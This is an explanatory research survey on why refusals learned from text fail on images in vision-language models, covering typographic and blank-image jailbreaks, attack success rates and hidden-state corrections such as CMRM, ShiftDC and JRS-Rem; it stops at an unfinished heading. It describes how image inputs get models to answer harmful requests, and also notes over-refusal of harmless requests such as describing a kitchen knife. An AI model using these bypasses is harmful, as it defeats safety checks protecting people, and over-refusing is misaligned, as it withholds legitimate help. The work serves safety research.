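# Why safety training on text does not carry over to images in vision-language models

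## How a language model receives images, and how large the safety gap is

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers usually build one around an existing language model, called the backbone. They attach an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into vectors, and train the combination to answer questions about pictures. The backbone has often already gone through safety alignment, the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Most of that training uses text. The VLM frequently answers a harmful request that comes with a picture, although it refuses the same request as text alone. Researchers agree that this happens, but they agree less on why.

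### From picture to answer

When a user uploads a photograph of a broken lamp and asks how to repair it, the image encoder divides the photograph into patches and computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each. A small network called the projector converts these vectors into image tokens, the kind of input the backbone was trained to process for words. The backbone processes the image tokens and the tokens for the user's question as one sequence, then writes the answer one token at a time. Word tokens are limited to a fixed list of vectors, one for each entry in the vocabulary, whereas an image token can be any vector the projector outputs and need not match the vector of any word.

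*MMALIGNER* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied four open models that recur in this literature. LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2.5-VL follow the plan above. Llama 3.2 Vision instead uses a cross-attention adapter, a set of extra layers that let the backbone use the image features while it processes the text, so the image never joins the row of tokens. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern as alignment, which maps each kind of input into a shared space, followed by fusion, which combines them.

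The backbone is a stack of layers, 28 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and 32 in LLaVA-1.5. Each layer takes one vector per token and outputs a new vector for each, mixing in information from earlier tokens. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer. Researchers mostly examine the hidden state of the last token in the prompt, because it can draw on everything before it and the model generates the first word of the answer from that position.

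A hidden state with several thousand numbers is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and a direction in that space can track some property of the input. To find a refusal direction, one averages the last-token hidden states of harmful requests that the model refused, averages those of harmless requests, and scales the difference to length one:

d = (m_refused − m_harmless) / ‖m_refused − m_harmless‖

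For a new input with hidden state e, the product (e − m_harmless) · d measures how far the input lies toward the refused requests. Zhang and colleagues computed such a direction from text alone and found that shifting hidden states along it made VLMs refuse even harmless questions about pictures.

### Why text refusals might be expected to cover images

The same backbone processes both text and images, and it has learned to refuse harmful requests. If a photograph of a weapon produces the same internal state as the word for that weapon, the model should refuse without any safety training on images. Li and colleagues note that the space shared by images and text is often anchored to text, which gives some reason to expect this.

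A dangerous picture may not produce the same internal state as equivalent text. Adaptation to vision, the training that turns a text-only backbone into a VLM, rewards correct descriptions and answers. A model can produce both without representing a dangerous picture in a way that triggers its refusals.

Safety training on text can fail to carry over to images in two ways, which the literature often merges. Adaptation to vision may weaken the refusals themselves, so that the VLM answers harmful requests its backbone used to refuse, even without an image. Or the refusals may survive on text, but adding an image keeps the model from triggering them. Detecting weakened refusals requires comparing the backbone before and after adaptation on identical text, while detecting untriggered refusals requires testing a single finished VLM on the same request with and without an image.

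LLaVA-NeXT refused only 30.35% of harmful text requests in the test by Zhang and colleagues, who attribute this to the weak initial safety alignment of its backbone, Mistral. The low rate alone does not show whether adapting Mistral to images weakened its safety further.

### Where the harm sits in a test input

The simplest test keeps the harmful request in the text and attaches an irrelevant picture, often a blank canvas. Because the request is the same, any change in refusals comes from the presence of the image. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) is designed entirely around this test. It sends each prompt to hosted and open models, once alone and once with a blank canvas, and compares the results prompt by prompt. It also includes harmless prompts, because otherwise a model that refuses more requests of every kind when an image is attached would look safer.

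Other tests put the harmful part of the request in the image. For example, the text asks how to make "the object shown", and only the image shows that the object is dangerous. The model has to identify the object and connect it to the question before it can recognize the request as harmful, so a harmful answer could result from poor perception as well as from a failure to refuse a request it understood.

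The request can also be written as words inside the picture. This is called a typographic attack, and FigStep is the best-known example. The words reach the backbone through the image encoder rather than as the text tokens on which it learned to refuse. Many benchmark items mix these designs. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a phrase along the bottom edge of the picture names an illicit activity, and the text prompt asks for the steps to carry it out.

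### Refusal rates and attack success rates

The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, as scored by a named judge. The two rates may not add up to 100%, because a model can also warn the user, ramble, or misread the picture.

An answer that only warns of the danger, without refusing, can pass under one safety rubric and fail under another. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) takes its rubric from the benchmark VLSBench, which has three outcomes: safe with refusal, safe with warning, and unsafe. The judge in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (2026) must count anything short of a clear refusal as a violation whenever the dataset labels the request unsafe.

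Some studies search the response for phrases such as "I cannot" instead of using a model judge. This takes little compute but makes predictable errors. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) measured refusals of harmless questions with a phrase list from the VLGuard benchmark. The list contains "self-care" and "harm reduction", so some cautious but helpful answers count as refusals, and the paper treats its rates as upper bounds. A model judge avoids this mistake by reading the whole response, but its verdict depends on its instructions. In *Compositional Unalignment*, the judge for harmful requests counts an answer with caveats as an answer. Zhang and colleagues instructed their refusal judge, GPT-4o mini, to count cautions, redirections and bare descriptions of the image as refusals.

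The attack success rate (ASR) can depend heavily on how success is defined. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL refused 36.53% of 772 harmful image requests. Llama Guard 3 Vision, a safety classifier, rated 86.01% of the same model's responses harmless, so roughly half the responses were neither refusals nor rated harmful. Counting every non-refusal as a successful attack gives an ASR of 63%, while counting only the responses the classifier rated harmful gives 14%.

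### The same requests with and without images

Zhang and colleagues measured the gap most directly, using the MM-SafetyBench benchmark, which provides each request both as text alone and as text with an image. They sent both versions of 972 samples from eight harmful categories to six models.

| Model | Refused, text only (%) | Refused, with image (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41.56 | 0.62 | 40.94 |
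| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.35 | 4.01 | 26.34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.00 | 49.79 | 32.21 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.23 | 49.28 | 26.95 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.02 | 57.00 | 26.02 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.03 | 46.91 | 22.12 |

For GPT-5.4-mini, this means about 807 refusals in text and 554 with images. The four models at the bottom of the table are more informative because they refuse most harmful text, so they have a working refusal behavior that an image could fail to trigger. They still refuse around half of the image versions, so the failure does not happen every time.

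The drops in refusal rate are more reliable than the rates themselves. LLaVA-1.5's 0.62% is six refusals out of 972. In a later experiment on 772 samples, apparently drawn from the same 972, the same unmodified model refuses 25.39%, or about 196. Both figures cannot be correct under one scoring rule. The later experiment did not simply count more responses as refusals, because Qwen2.5-VL's rate fell from 49.79% to 36.53%. Within the table, the two columns were presumably scored by the same judge, and scoring alone is unlikely to explain a drop of more than 20 points in all six models.

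A more serious worry is that the image versions of the requests may be vaguer, which would make fewer refusals reasonable. Zhang and colleagues checked this by having GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash judge whether the two versions of each request carry the same intent. The judges answered yes for 97% and 98% of the harmful pairs. But the published instructions weaken this result. They list the judge's input as the text-only prompt and "the text part" of the image prompt, and don't mention the image. If the judges did not receive the image, they could not confirm that it supplies the harmful content missing from the text.

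In their other check, which is better, GPT-5.4-mini compared the open models' non-refusals with the original text request. Between 83.05% (LLaVA-1.5) and 97.67% (Qwen2.5-VL) addressed that request at least in part, so the models had generally understood what the user wanted. For LLaVA-NeXT, though, 68.75% of the answers were partial and only 25% were complete. The percentages also do not fit the full number of non-refusals (488 for Qwen2.5-VL), so they seem to come from a smaller sample.

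Even with intent held equal, the paired test both adds an image and removes harmful words from the text. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) separates these two changes by testing every combination of three types of text query and eight image conditions in ten VLMs. When the text was plainly harmful, five of the ten models refused more than 90% of the time whatever the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate fell from 90.7% with no image to 76.9% with a harmful one, and in about half of the cases where it switched from refusing to complying, it referred to the image before complying. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 85.6% of harmful text queries without an image and 88 to 99% with any image attached, even a blank one.

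Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a blank image was enough to get a harmful answer. That evidently does not hold for every model. In these ten VLMs, refusals depended mainly on the text, which suggests that much of the drop in the paired test comes from moving the harmful content from the text to the image.

Models can evidently refuse harmful requests written inside a picture, but how reliably they do so seems to depend on what the accompanying text asks of them. With a neutral text query, the ten models refused 61 to 100% of harmful requests rendered as text in an image, against 10 to 93% of natural harmful photographs. Zhang and colleagues found that their four open models refused between 0 and 22.73% of FigStep prompts, which add instructions that lead the model to continue what it reads. The two studies also tested different models, and the percentages from Zhang and colleagues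 are consistent with a set of only 22 prompts.

### Image tests in system cards

The natural place to find the same comparison for larger and newer models would be system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with a new model. Three OpenAI cards from July to September 2026 include tests with disallowed requests that combine text and an image. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of that family, complied with policy in 99.9% of responses on hate, 97.5% on extremism, 98.9% on self-harm and 98.6% on erotic content. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update, reports 98.6%, 95.0%, 92.3% and 98.6% in the same categories for the model at its lowest reasoning setting. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra generally improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, apart from a decline on hate that was not statistically significant.

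These scores count any response that doesn't break policy as a success, even if the model doesn't refuse, so they are not refusal rates. None of the three cards compares the same request in text and in image form. The July card includes text scores in overlapping categories, and Sol's are lower than its image scores, at 98.2% on hate, 96.2% on extremism and 94.5% on self-harm. This doesn't show that pictures make Sol safer, because OpenAI built the text set around conversations that its existing models had handled badly, while the image set is a separate collection that dates from the launch of ChatGPT agent. The scores therefore don't show whether a drop like GPT-5.4-mini's 26 points persists in GPT-5.6 or GPT-6. In the July card, OpenAI also forecasts how often Sol would violate policy in everyday use by replaying past ChatGPT conversations with the new model, but it excluded conversations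 with images.

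## Where image inputs land inside the model

The backbone learned to refuse from text. One explanation for the gap is that image tokens are out-of-distribution, meaning they put the backbone in a state that text never produces, where the refusals it learned no longer apply. Three studies from 2024 and 2025 tested this explanation, mostly on LLaVA-1.5 and similar models. Newer models behave differently in some of the same tests.

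### Replacing the picture

*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2025) uses VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful requests that each come with a harmless picture but make sense without it. Liu and colleagues sent each request with its original picture, with a blank picture, with random noise added to the original, with a caption instead of a picture, and on its own. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged the answers. The table gives the unsafe rate, the share of answers judged unsafe, for two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and for ShareGPT4V, a similar model trained on more detailed captions.

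| Model | Original (%) | Blank (%) | Noise (%) | Caption (%) | Text alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.53 | 56.87 | 57.21 | 5.52 | 1.91 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.80 | 38.51 | 32.88 | 1.25 | 0.68 |
| ShareGPT4V | 57.09 | 52.36 | 55.29 | 5.32 | 4.13 |

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, a blank picture accounts for 55 points of the 60-point drop in safety between text alone and the original picture. For the 13B model, the blank picture reduces safety more than the original does. What the picture shows evidently matters little here. Both models answer safely almost every time when given only text, so they can still refuse these requests after being adapted to vision, but adding an image keeps them from doing so.

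The effect was smaller on 330 jailbreak prompts, which people wrote to get around refusals. LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate rose from 12.73% with the text alone to 23.94% with a blank picture added.

Liu and colleagues then plotted the last token's hidden state at the top layer in two dimensions. Inputs without a picture formed one cluster, and inputs with any picture, even a blank one, formed another. They concluded that the picture moves the hidden state out of the region where the backbone learned to refuse. The plot alone can't establish that, because LLaVA-1.5 turns a picture into 576 tokens, and any change of format that large might separate the clusters, whether or not it affects refusals.

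### Moving the hidden state back

A better test is to undo the representation shift, the change in the hidden state that comes with the image, and see whether the model refuses again. Liu and colleagues did this with a correction called CMRM, which needs no training:

h* = h_o + α(h_t − h_c)

Here h_o is the last token's hidden state for the request with its picture, h_t is the state for the request alone, and h_c is the state for the request with a meaningless picture. The difference h_t − h_c points from the state with a meaningless picture to the state with no picture, and α sets how far to move h_o in that direction. With α = 1, the formula rearranges to h_t + (h_o − h_c), which is the text-only state plus what the request's picture adds beyond a meaningless one.

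Computing a separate correction for each request cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate from 61.53% to 3.15%. Using one direction for the whole dataset takes less compute and cut the rate to 5.41%. The model's accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, fell only slightly, from 68.03% to 66.14%.

Two equations in the paper have conflicting signs. Equation 3 adds the difference h_t − h_c, as above, but equation 6, which defines the edit at each layer, subtracts it. Taken literally, equation 6 would push the state further from text. The conflict appears in both Liu and colleagues' 2024 preprint and the ACL version. Their plots show the corrected states moving toward the text cluster, so they presumably used the plus sign in their experiments.

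The 3.15% is weaker evidence for the explanation than it looks. If the request comes with a blank picture and the meaningless picture is also blank, h_o equals h_c and the formula returns h_t. The model then answers from the state it would have had with no picture, so its refusal is unsurprising. This shows that the text-only state is enough for a refusal, but not which property of the shifted state had prevented one. Some of the "safe" answers may also be non-answers. In one of the paper's examples, the per-request version at α = 1 responds to a harmful request with a statement that the user's meaning is unclear.

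CMRM also reduced unsafe responses much less on other benchmarks. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) reports that it lowered the average unsafe rate of a LLaVA-1.5-7B variant only from 50.4% to 45.2%. On FigStep, which writes the harmful request inside the picture, the rate rose from 59.0% to 62.8%. Judging by the formula, this may be because FigStep's text is harmless by itself, so the text-only state that CMRM restores gives the model nothing to refuse.

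### Toxic pictures and their captions

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, studied images that are themselves toxic. They paired 20,531 such images with captions and asked models to describe either the image or the caption. Qwen-VL-Chat refused to describe 86.90% of the captions about guns and 5.72% of the gun images.

To find where refusal starts, researchers converted the hidden state at each layer into a probability for every word in the vocabulary, as if the model had to answer at that point. For toxic text, words of apology such as "sorry" became more likely at specific layers. At those layers, the hidden states of toxic images differed from those of the matching captions. Adding the captions' hidden states to the images' hidden states made the model refuse more often.

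The objection to CMRM applies here too. The caption's hidden states carry content that the model already refuses in text, so adding them both supplies the missing information and moves the image's representation closer to text. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a harmful image represented in the wrong place from one whose harm the model never detected, a distinction that is disputed separately.

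Xu and colleagues' training method, TGA, is meant to produce the right hidden states from the image alone. While the model is being adapted to vision, TGA retrieves text related to each image and uses it to guide where the image lands among the backbone's hidden states. It uses no safety examples with images. The resulting model refused 30.83% of gun images, compared with 1.95% for LLaVA-1.6, but this is still far below the rate at which Qwen-VL-Chat refused gun captions.

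The gain may not be an improvement in safety. The categories include knives and alcohol, and the model is only asked to describe the image. A user who can't see well may have an ordinary reason to want a photograph of a kitchen knife or a drink described, and refusing helps nobody. The result could equally mean that Qwen-VL-Chat refuses too many captions. The comparison is good evidence that the model treats images and text differently, but much weaker evidence about which treatment is right.

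### Measuring the modality gap

Neither study asked whether models with a larger separation between image and text vectors, the modality gap, are less safe. Yang and colleagues did, using a measure called the modality integration rate (MIR):

MIR = log Σ_k FID(image vectors at layer k, text vectors at layer k)

The Fréchet distance (FID) compares the averages of two sets of vectors and how each set spreads around its average. Before computing it, MIR rescales the vectors so that text vectors have an average length of one, and removes outliers. A higher MIR means a larger gap between the two sets.

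Yang and colleagues compared MIR with unsafe rates on HADES, a benchmark of 750 harmful prompts paired with images. The correlation was 0.71 when MIR was measured after fine-tuning and 0.78 when it was measured after pretraining, the earlier stage in which the projector learns from images and captions. The two MIR measurements correlated at 0.93, so models with a large gap after pretraining tend to have one after fine-tuning too.

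These correlations are based on very few models. The appendix lists MIR for six checkpoints, of which four are versions of LLaVA-1.5 and one appears to be Yang and colleagues' own modified model. The two 7B versions have identical pretraining scores, as do the two 13B versions, so each pair probably shares a projector. To pass the usual 5% significance test, a correlation has to exceed 0.88 with five independent models or 0.81 with six, so neither 0.71 nor 0.78 would pass.

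Model size is another possible explanation. The 13B versions have a smaller gap than the 7B versions, but Liu and colleagues found the 13B model safer on text alone as well.

In the same study, the straight-line distances between image and text vectors in LLaVA-1.5-7B were more than 30 times those between text vectors. Most of this gap probably comes from a difference in length between image and text vectors. If they were equally long, differences in direction could produce a ratio near 30 only if the text vectors were almost identical. LLaVA's backbone rescales each vector before a layer uses it, which removes much of a difference in length, so the ratio probably overstates how far apart images and text are inside the model.

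### Closing the gap during pretraining

Yang and colleagues also changed the gap directly, which is more informative than the correlation. Their method, ReGap, adds a penalty to the loss that the projector minimizes in pretraining:

L_total = L_caption + α · (1/mn) Σ_a Σ_b ‖v_a − t_b‖²

L_caption trains the model to generate the right caption. The penalty is the average squared distance between the m image tokens v_a and the n caption tokens t_b, and α scales it so that it doesn't outweigh the caption loss. This stage trains only the projector, so ReGap can move the image tokens but can't change the backbone. Because the penalty compares every image token with every caption token, it pulls each image token toward the caption's average vector and does not specifically pull the part of a photograph that shows a gun toward the word "gun".

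The table shows some of the resulting unsafe rates. SimCLIP is an image encoder trained to resist deliberate tampering with images, and Vicuna-7B is the language model LLaVA was built on, before it was adapted to vision. Beaver-dam-7B, a safety classifier, labeled the answers.

| Model | HADES, web photographs (%) | FigStep (%) | Average of seven tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, text only | 26.1 | 0.5 | 12.4 |
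| LLaVA-1.5-7B variant | 68.3 | 59.0 | 50.4 |
| The same with ReGap | 52.0 | 58.8 | 44.8 |
| The same with SimCLIP | 56.8 | 56.8 | 44.2 |
| The same with both | 38.5 | 44.0 | 33.5 |

On this model, ReGap alone helps most on HADES prompts with photographs from the web, where the gain is 16.3 points. It barely changes the result on FigStep. On average, ReGap removes 5.6 points of the 38-point difference between LLaVA and its text-only backbone. SimCLIP, which doesn't target the modality gap, does slightly better.

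ReGap helped the other two models more. ShareGPT4V's average fell from 39.5% to 30.6%, closing about a third of the gap to Vicuna's 12.4%. MiniGPT-4 fell from 54.4% to 30.1% on HADES, close to Vicuna's 26.1%. But Yang and colleagues had only part of MiniGPT-4's training data, and their version couldn't follow the instructions in the other two benchmarks, so its result is weaker evidence of how ReGap would affect a working model.

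The published MIR scores make distance look even less important. ReGap appears to have lowered the LLaVA variant's MIR, measured after fine-tuning, from 3.81 to 1.85, which is about a sevenfold reduction in total distance if the logarithm is natural. The average unsafe rate fell by 5.6 points. Without ReGap, ShareGPT4V has a higher MIR than this modified model (2.53 against 1.85) but a lower unsafe rate (39.5% against 44.8%).

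An average over all image tokens may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) attributes the failure to the few tokens that carry the dangerous part of a picture. These tokens don't land near the backbone's representations of unsafe concepts, and their signal fades from layer to layer. The paper's correction changes only 0.5% to 1% of the image tokens, so a measure like MIR would barely detect the failure.

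### Projectors and the shared vocabulary

Research on adversarial attacks gives another reason to think of images as foreign to the backbone. Text jailbreaks written against one model often work on another, but images optimized to break one VLM had mostly failed on others. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) attribute this difference to how each input enters the model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, the ICLR 2026 version of the argument, states most directly that text enters through a shared vocabulary, whereas images enter through each model's own projector. An image therefore acts more like a direct change to one model's internal state than like shared data.

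Gupta and colleagues prove a simple version of this for two models that compute the same outputs but whose internal vectors are rotated relative to each other. Any change to the input affects both models equally. But if a change to one model's internal vector is copied to the other model, it has on average only about √(2/(πH)) of its original effect, where H is the number of dimensions in the vector. For H = 4,096, that is roughly 1%.

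In a comparison of real VLMs on 100 small test images, no two models represented the images similarly right after the projector, but models with the same backbone represented them similarly by the last layer.

This supports the idea that image tokens start in a region unfamiliar to the backbone, but it also shows that the backbone can move them into a region shared with text before the model answers. A large distance at the input may therefore not persist to the layers where refusal starts. The study covers only models with a separate projector, and its attacks use optimized images, so it doesn't directly explain why an ordinary photograph or a blank image reduces refusals.

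Research on accuracy supports the same conclusion. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaced words in test questions with pictures of the things they named, and accuracy fell by 13.5 points with one picture and around 20 with more. Accuracy fell substantially less when the pictures showed the written words instead. Both kinds of picture go through the image encoder, so most of the loss came from difficulty recognizing natural images. The ten VLMs from the previous section similarly refused harmful words inside an image more often than harmful photographs. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that the consequences of the modality gap, and the remedies for it, vary by task.

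### Blank pictures in newer models

*The Uncontrolled Variable* found that a blank picture does not make every VLM of this kind less safe, which suggests that unfamiliar image tokens don't simply switch refusals off. The table gives the share of 100 harmful prompts that got a harmful answer. Comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows, because the hosted and open models may not have received the same prompts.

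| Model | Text alone (%) | With blank image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 | 13 |
| InternVL3-8B | 5 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4 | 7 |
| Pixtral-12B | 48 | 81 |

Only the changes for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Pixtral-12B are statistically significant, and two of those three are improvements. LLaVA-1.5-7B showed a rise of 39 points, consistent with what Liu and colleagues had found. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved, but its refusal rate for harmless requests on sensitive topics rose from 12% to 63%.

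In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, adding a blank image changed the refusal rate on plainly harmful text by −7.4 to +10 points across ten models, and by less than 2 points in six of them.

The extra length of the input does not explain these shifts. *The Uncontrolled Variable* tested this on Qwen3-VL-8B, which refused 54% of a set of sensitive but harmless prompts, both on their own and with about 2,300 tokens of irrelevant text added. With a blank canvas of about the same number of tokens instead, it refused 86%. Image tokens evidently have an effect that text tokens don't, but in this model they make refusals more likely. Across three generations of one model family, the blank canvas raised such refusals by 8, 1 and 28 percentage points. A change that abrupt suggests that the direction of the effect depends on training, although the study was done without access to the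 models' internals or training data.

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* found between 48 and 130 neurons per model, each a single number in a layer's computation, that help cause refusals of harmful text. Setting them to their usual values for safe requests cut refusals of harmful text by 43 points on average. It also cut refusals by 20 points when the text was neutral and only the picture was harmful, so some harmful pictures must affect the same neurons that help the model refuse harmful text. A matching search with harmful images found at most nine neurons per model, and their effect mostly disappeared on new images. This difference between text and images also appears in models whose developers describe them as natively multimodal, so attaching an image encoder to a finished language model can't be the only cause.

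### How much distance explains

On VLSafe, the mere presence of a picture explains about nine tenths of the rise in LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe answers. ReGap most directly tests the narrower claim that unsafe answers rise because image inputs land far from text inputs inside the model. Shrinking that distance removed about a seventh of the average safety gap in the LLaVA variant and a third in ShareGPT4V, but had almost no effect on LLaVA when the harmful request was written inside the picture. A seventh to a third is a reasonable estimate of the distance's contribution in models of that generation. The estimate probably doesn't carry over to newer models, where a blank image can raise refusals, lower them or leave them unchanged.

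## Whether the model misses the harm or recognises it and still answers

A VLM that answers a harmful request about a picture may have missed the harm, or it may have recognised the harm and answered anyway. Moving its hidden states back toward those it produces for text can restore refusals in both cases, so the success of a correction like CMRM doesn't show which one happened. The right fix depends on which it was, because a model that misses the harm has to get better at interpreting pictures, while one that recognises it already has the information it needs to refuse.

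*Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the model misses how harmful a request is because an image moves the hidden state toward the region where the backbone puts harmless text. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model recognises the harm, but the image moves the model into a state that doesn't trigger a refusal.

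### Evidence that the model underrates the danger

Zou and colleagues made two versions of each input, one with a picture and one with a caption written by the VLM in place of the picture. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the model's hidden states to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones. In the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, the probes were right about 90% of the time with captions and about 65% with pictures.

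They also applied probes trained on the caption versions to the picture versions. These probes labelled about 95% of the harmless inputs and 70% of the harmful ones as safe, so most of the errors were harmful inputs labelled safe. But pictures shift every hidden state a long way, so a classifier trained only on text may put most of them on one side of its boundary, whatever causes the shift.

The link to behavior is more convincing. Zou and colleagues used text to compute a safety direction, which points from the average harmful input to the average harmless one. They then measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the average shift that pictures caused, where 1 means the two directions match and 0 means they are at right angles. The similarity was above 0.7 for requests that got a harmful answer and below 0.2 for requests that didn't. Blank pictures also gave a positive value,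 so some of the movement toward "safe" doesn't depend on what the picture shows.

### Undoing only part of the shift

Their correction, ShiftDC, removes the part of the shift that lies along the safety direction and keeps the rest:

x̂ = x_image − [(x_image − x_caption) · u] u

Here x_image and x_caption are the last token's hidden states for the two versions, and u is the safety direction scaled to length one. The term in square brackets measures how far the picture moved the state along u.

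An example with invented numbers shows why removing only this part could help. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, and the model refuses whenever the first is at least 3. A harmful text prompt has the state (4, 1), so the model refuses it. Adding an image shifts the state by (−2, 4) to (2, 5), so the model answers. Undoing the whole shift would restore the refusal but discard what the image contributed. If only the shift in the first coordinate is undone, the state becomes (4, 5), and the model refuses while keeping the visual content.

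On LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShiftDC cut the attack success rate from 70.5% to 43.6% on MM-SafetyBench pictures that combine a generated image with written keywords, and from 62.4% to 8.5% on FigStep. The model's score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability, went from 30.5 to 30.4. Zou and colleagues counted any response without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, which tends to inflate the rate.

Their baseline results fit the explanation less well. With generated images that contained no writing, the attack success rate was lower than with text alone in three of the five models they tested, including LLaVA-1.5-7B (45.4% against 49.2%). If pictures generally made requests look safer, these images should have raised the rate.

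Like the earlier corrections, ShiftDC uses text that may already state the harm. The arithmetic in the example is the same whether the first coordinate measures how dangerous the request seems or how close the model is to refusing, so ShiftDC's success is compatible with both explanations.

### Harmful answers that contain warnings

Wei and colleagues object that moving the harm into the picture also changes the wording of the request, and that some harms, such as fraud, are hard to show in a picture, so they ran their main analysis on requests that state the harm in the text.

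Researchers gave three models 7,290 harmful inputs and 3,000 harmless ones, then split the harmful inputs into those the model refused and those it answered. At layer 19 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the direction along which the hidden states varied most separated harmless inputs from harmful ones. The direction with the next most variation separated refused inputs from answered ones. In the middle and later layers, linear probes sorted the three groups with near-perfect F1 scores, which penalize both missed members and false matches. The harmful inputs that the model answered formed a group of their own. They should have fallen among the harmless inputs if the model had mistaken them for harmless.

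The separation between harmful and harmless inputs may partly reflect differences in image style. The harmless inputs came from LLaVA's training data, while the harmful ones came from HADES and MM-SafetyBench, which contain many generated images and printed keywords, so a probe could tell them apart by style. The comparison between refused and answered requests is less exposed to this problem because both groups came from the same two benchmarks.

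Wei and colleagues also found safety warnings in a substantial fraction of the harmful answers. Some are unambiguous, such as a reminder that the activity is illegal. But they searched for warnings using a list of phrases that includes "please note that" and "it is essential to", which are common in ordinary instructions. In one of the paper's examples, "it is essential to" introduces advice on avoiding detection. The unambiguous warning in that example comes at the end, after the harmful steps, so it may be a reaction to the answer and not a sign that the model recognised the harm beforehand.

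### Removing the jailbreak-related shift

The safety direction in ShiftDC separates harmful from harmless text. Wei and colleagues instead computed a jailbreak direction from harmful inputs alone, pointing from those the model refused to those it answered:

j = (m_answered − m_refused) / ‖m_answered − m_refused‖

s = (h_image − h_text) · j

Here m_answered and m_refused are the average hidden states of answered and refused requests, and j is the direction from m_refused to m_answered. The hidden states for a request with and without its picture are h_image and h_text. The jailbreak-related shift, s, measures how far the picture moved the request toward the answered group. The correction, JRS-Rem, subtracts s·j from h_image when s is more than a fifth of the length of the whole shift from h_text to h_image. Estimating j takes only 50 answered and 50 refused examples.

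The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for LLaVA-1.5-7B when the text states the harm and the picture combines a generated image with keywords. An attack counted as successful if at least two of three checks (a phrase list and two safety classifiers) flagged the response as harmful.

| Correction | HADES (%) | MM-SafetyBench (%) | RedTeam2K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9 | 81.4 | 49.8 |
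| CMRM | 74.5 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| ShiftDC | 72.9 | 45.7 | 42.5 |
| JRS-Rem | 12.4 | 11.7 | 21.9 |

Removing an equally large component along a random direction left the attack success rate at 84.2% on HADES and 81.7% on MM-SafetyBench. Wei and colleagues also took requests the model had refused and shifted their representations along the jailbreak direction. The model then answered 67.7% to 80.1% of them, depending on the size of the shift. With random shifts of the same size, it answered at most 1.6%. JRS-Rem lowered the MM-Vet score by half a point and did not lower scores on two other tests of ordinary ability.

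These results show that the direction controls refusal in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but not that the model still recognises the harm when it answers. The model would also answer if the push made the request look harmless. Checking whether a probe can still detect the harm in the hidden state after the push would test this more directly.

Attacks with these inputs also succeed less often on newer models. Before any correction, the attack success rate (ASR) on the same HADES test was 11.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 2.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

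### Harm in the words and harm in the picture

Zou and colleagues based their explanation on harm that the model has to infer from the picture, while in Wei and colleagues' main data the harm is in the text. Each explanation may be right about its own inputs, since LLaVA-1.5 could easily miss what a picture implies and still recognise an explicit request.

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) tests how much this difference matters in newer models by pairing HADES images with either the original harmful text or a neutral sentence asking how to perform the activity shown. With the neutral sentence, refusal rates fell from 94.7% to 62.0% for Qwen3-VL, from 76.6% to 16.7% for InternVL 3.5, and from 85.7% to 17.9% for Gemma 3. These models usually refuse when the text states the harm, even with an image attached, so the unresolved question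 is mostly about harm in the image.

Wei and colleagues also tested JRS-Rem on HADES, where the text alone is harmless and the picture carries the harm. It cut the ASR from 67.0% to 35.3% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 67.7% to 3.6% in InternVL-Chat-19B. By the formula, the corrected hidden state has the same position along j as the harmless text alone. If the model now refuses because of the harm, the rest of the hidden state must still contain information about it from the picture. That would support the view that the model recognises harm even when only the picture carries it.

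But the pictures in this test had the harmful keywords written on them, so the result is only weak evidence about ordinary photographs. The judging rule also counts a confused or evasive response as a refusal.

### Pushing harmless prompts into refusal

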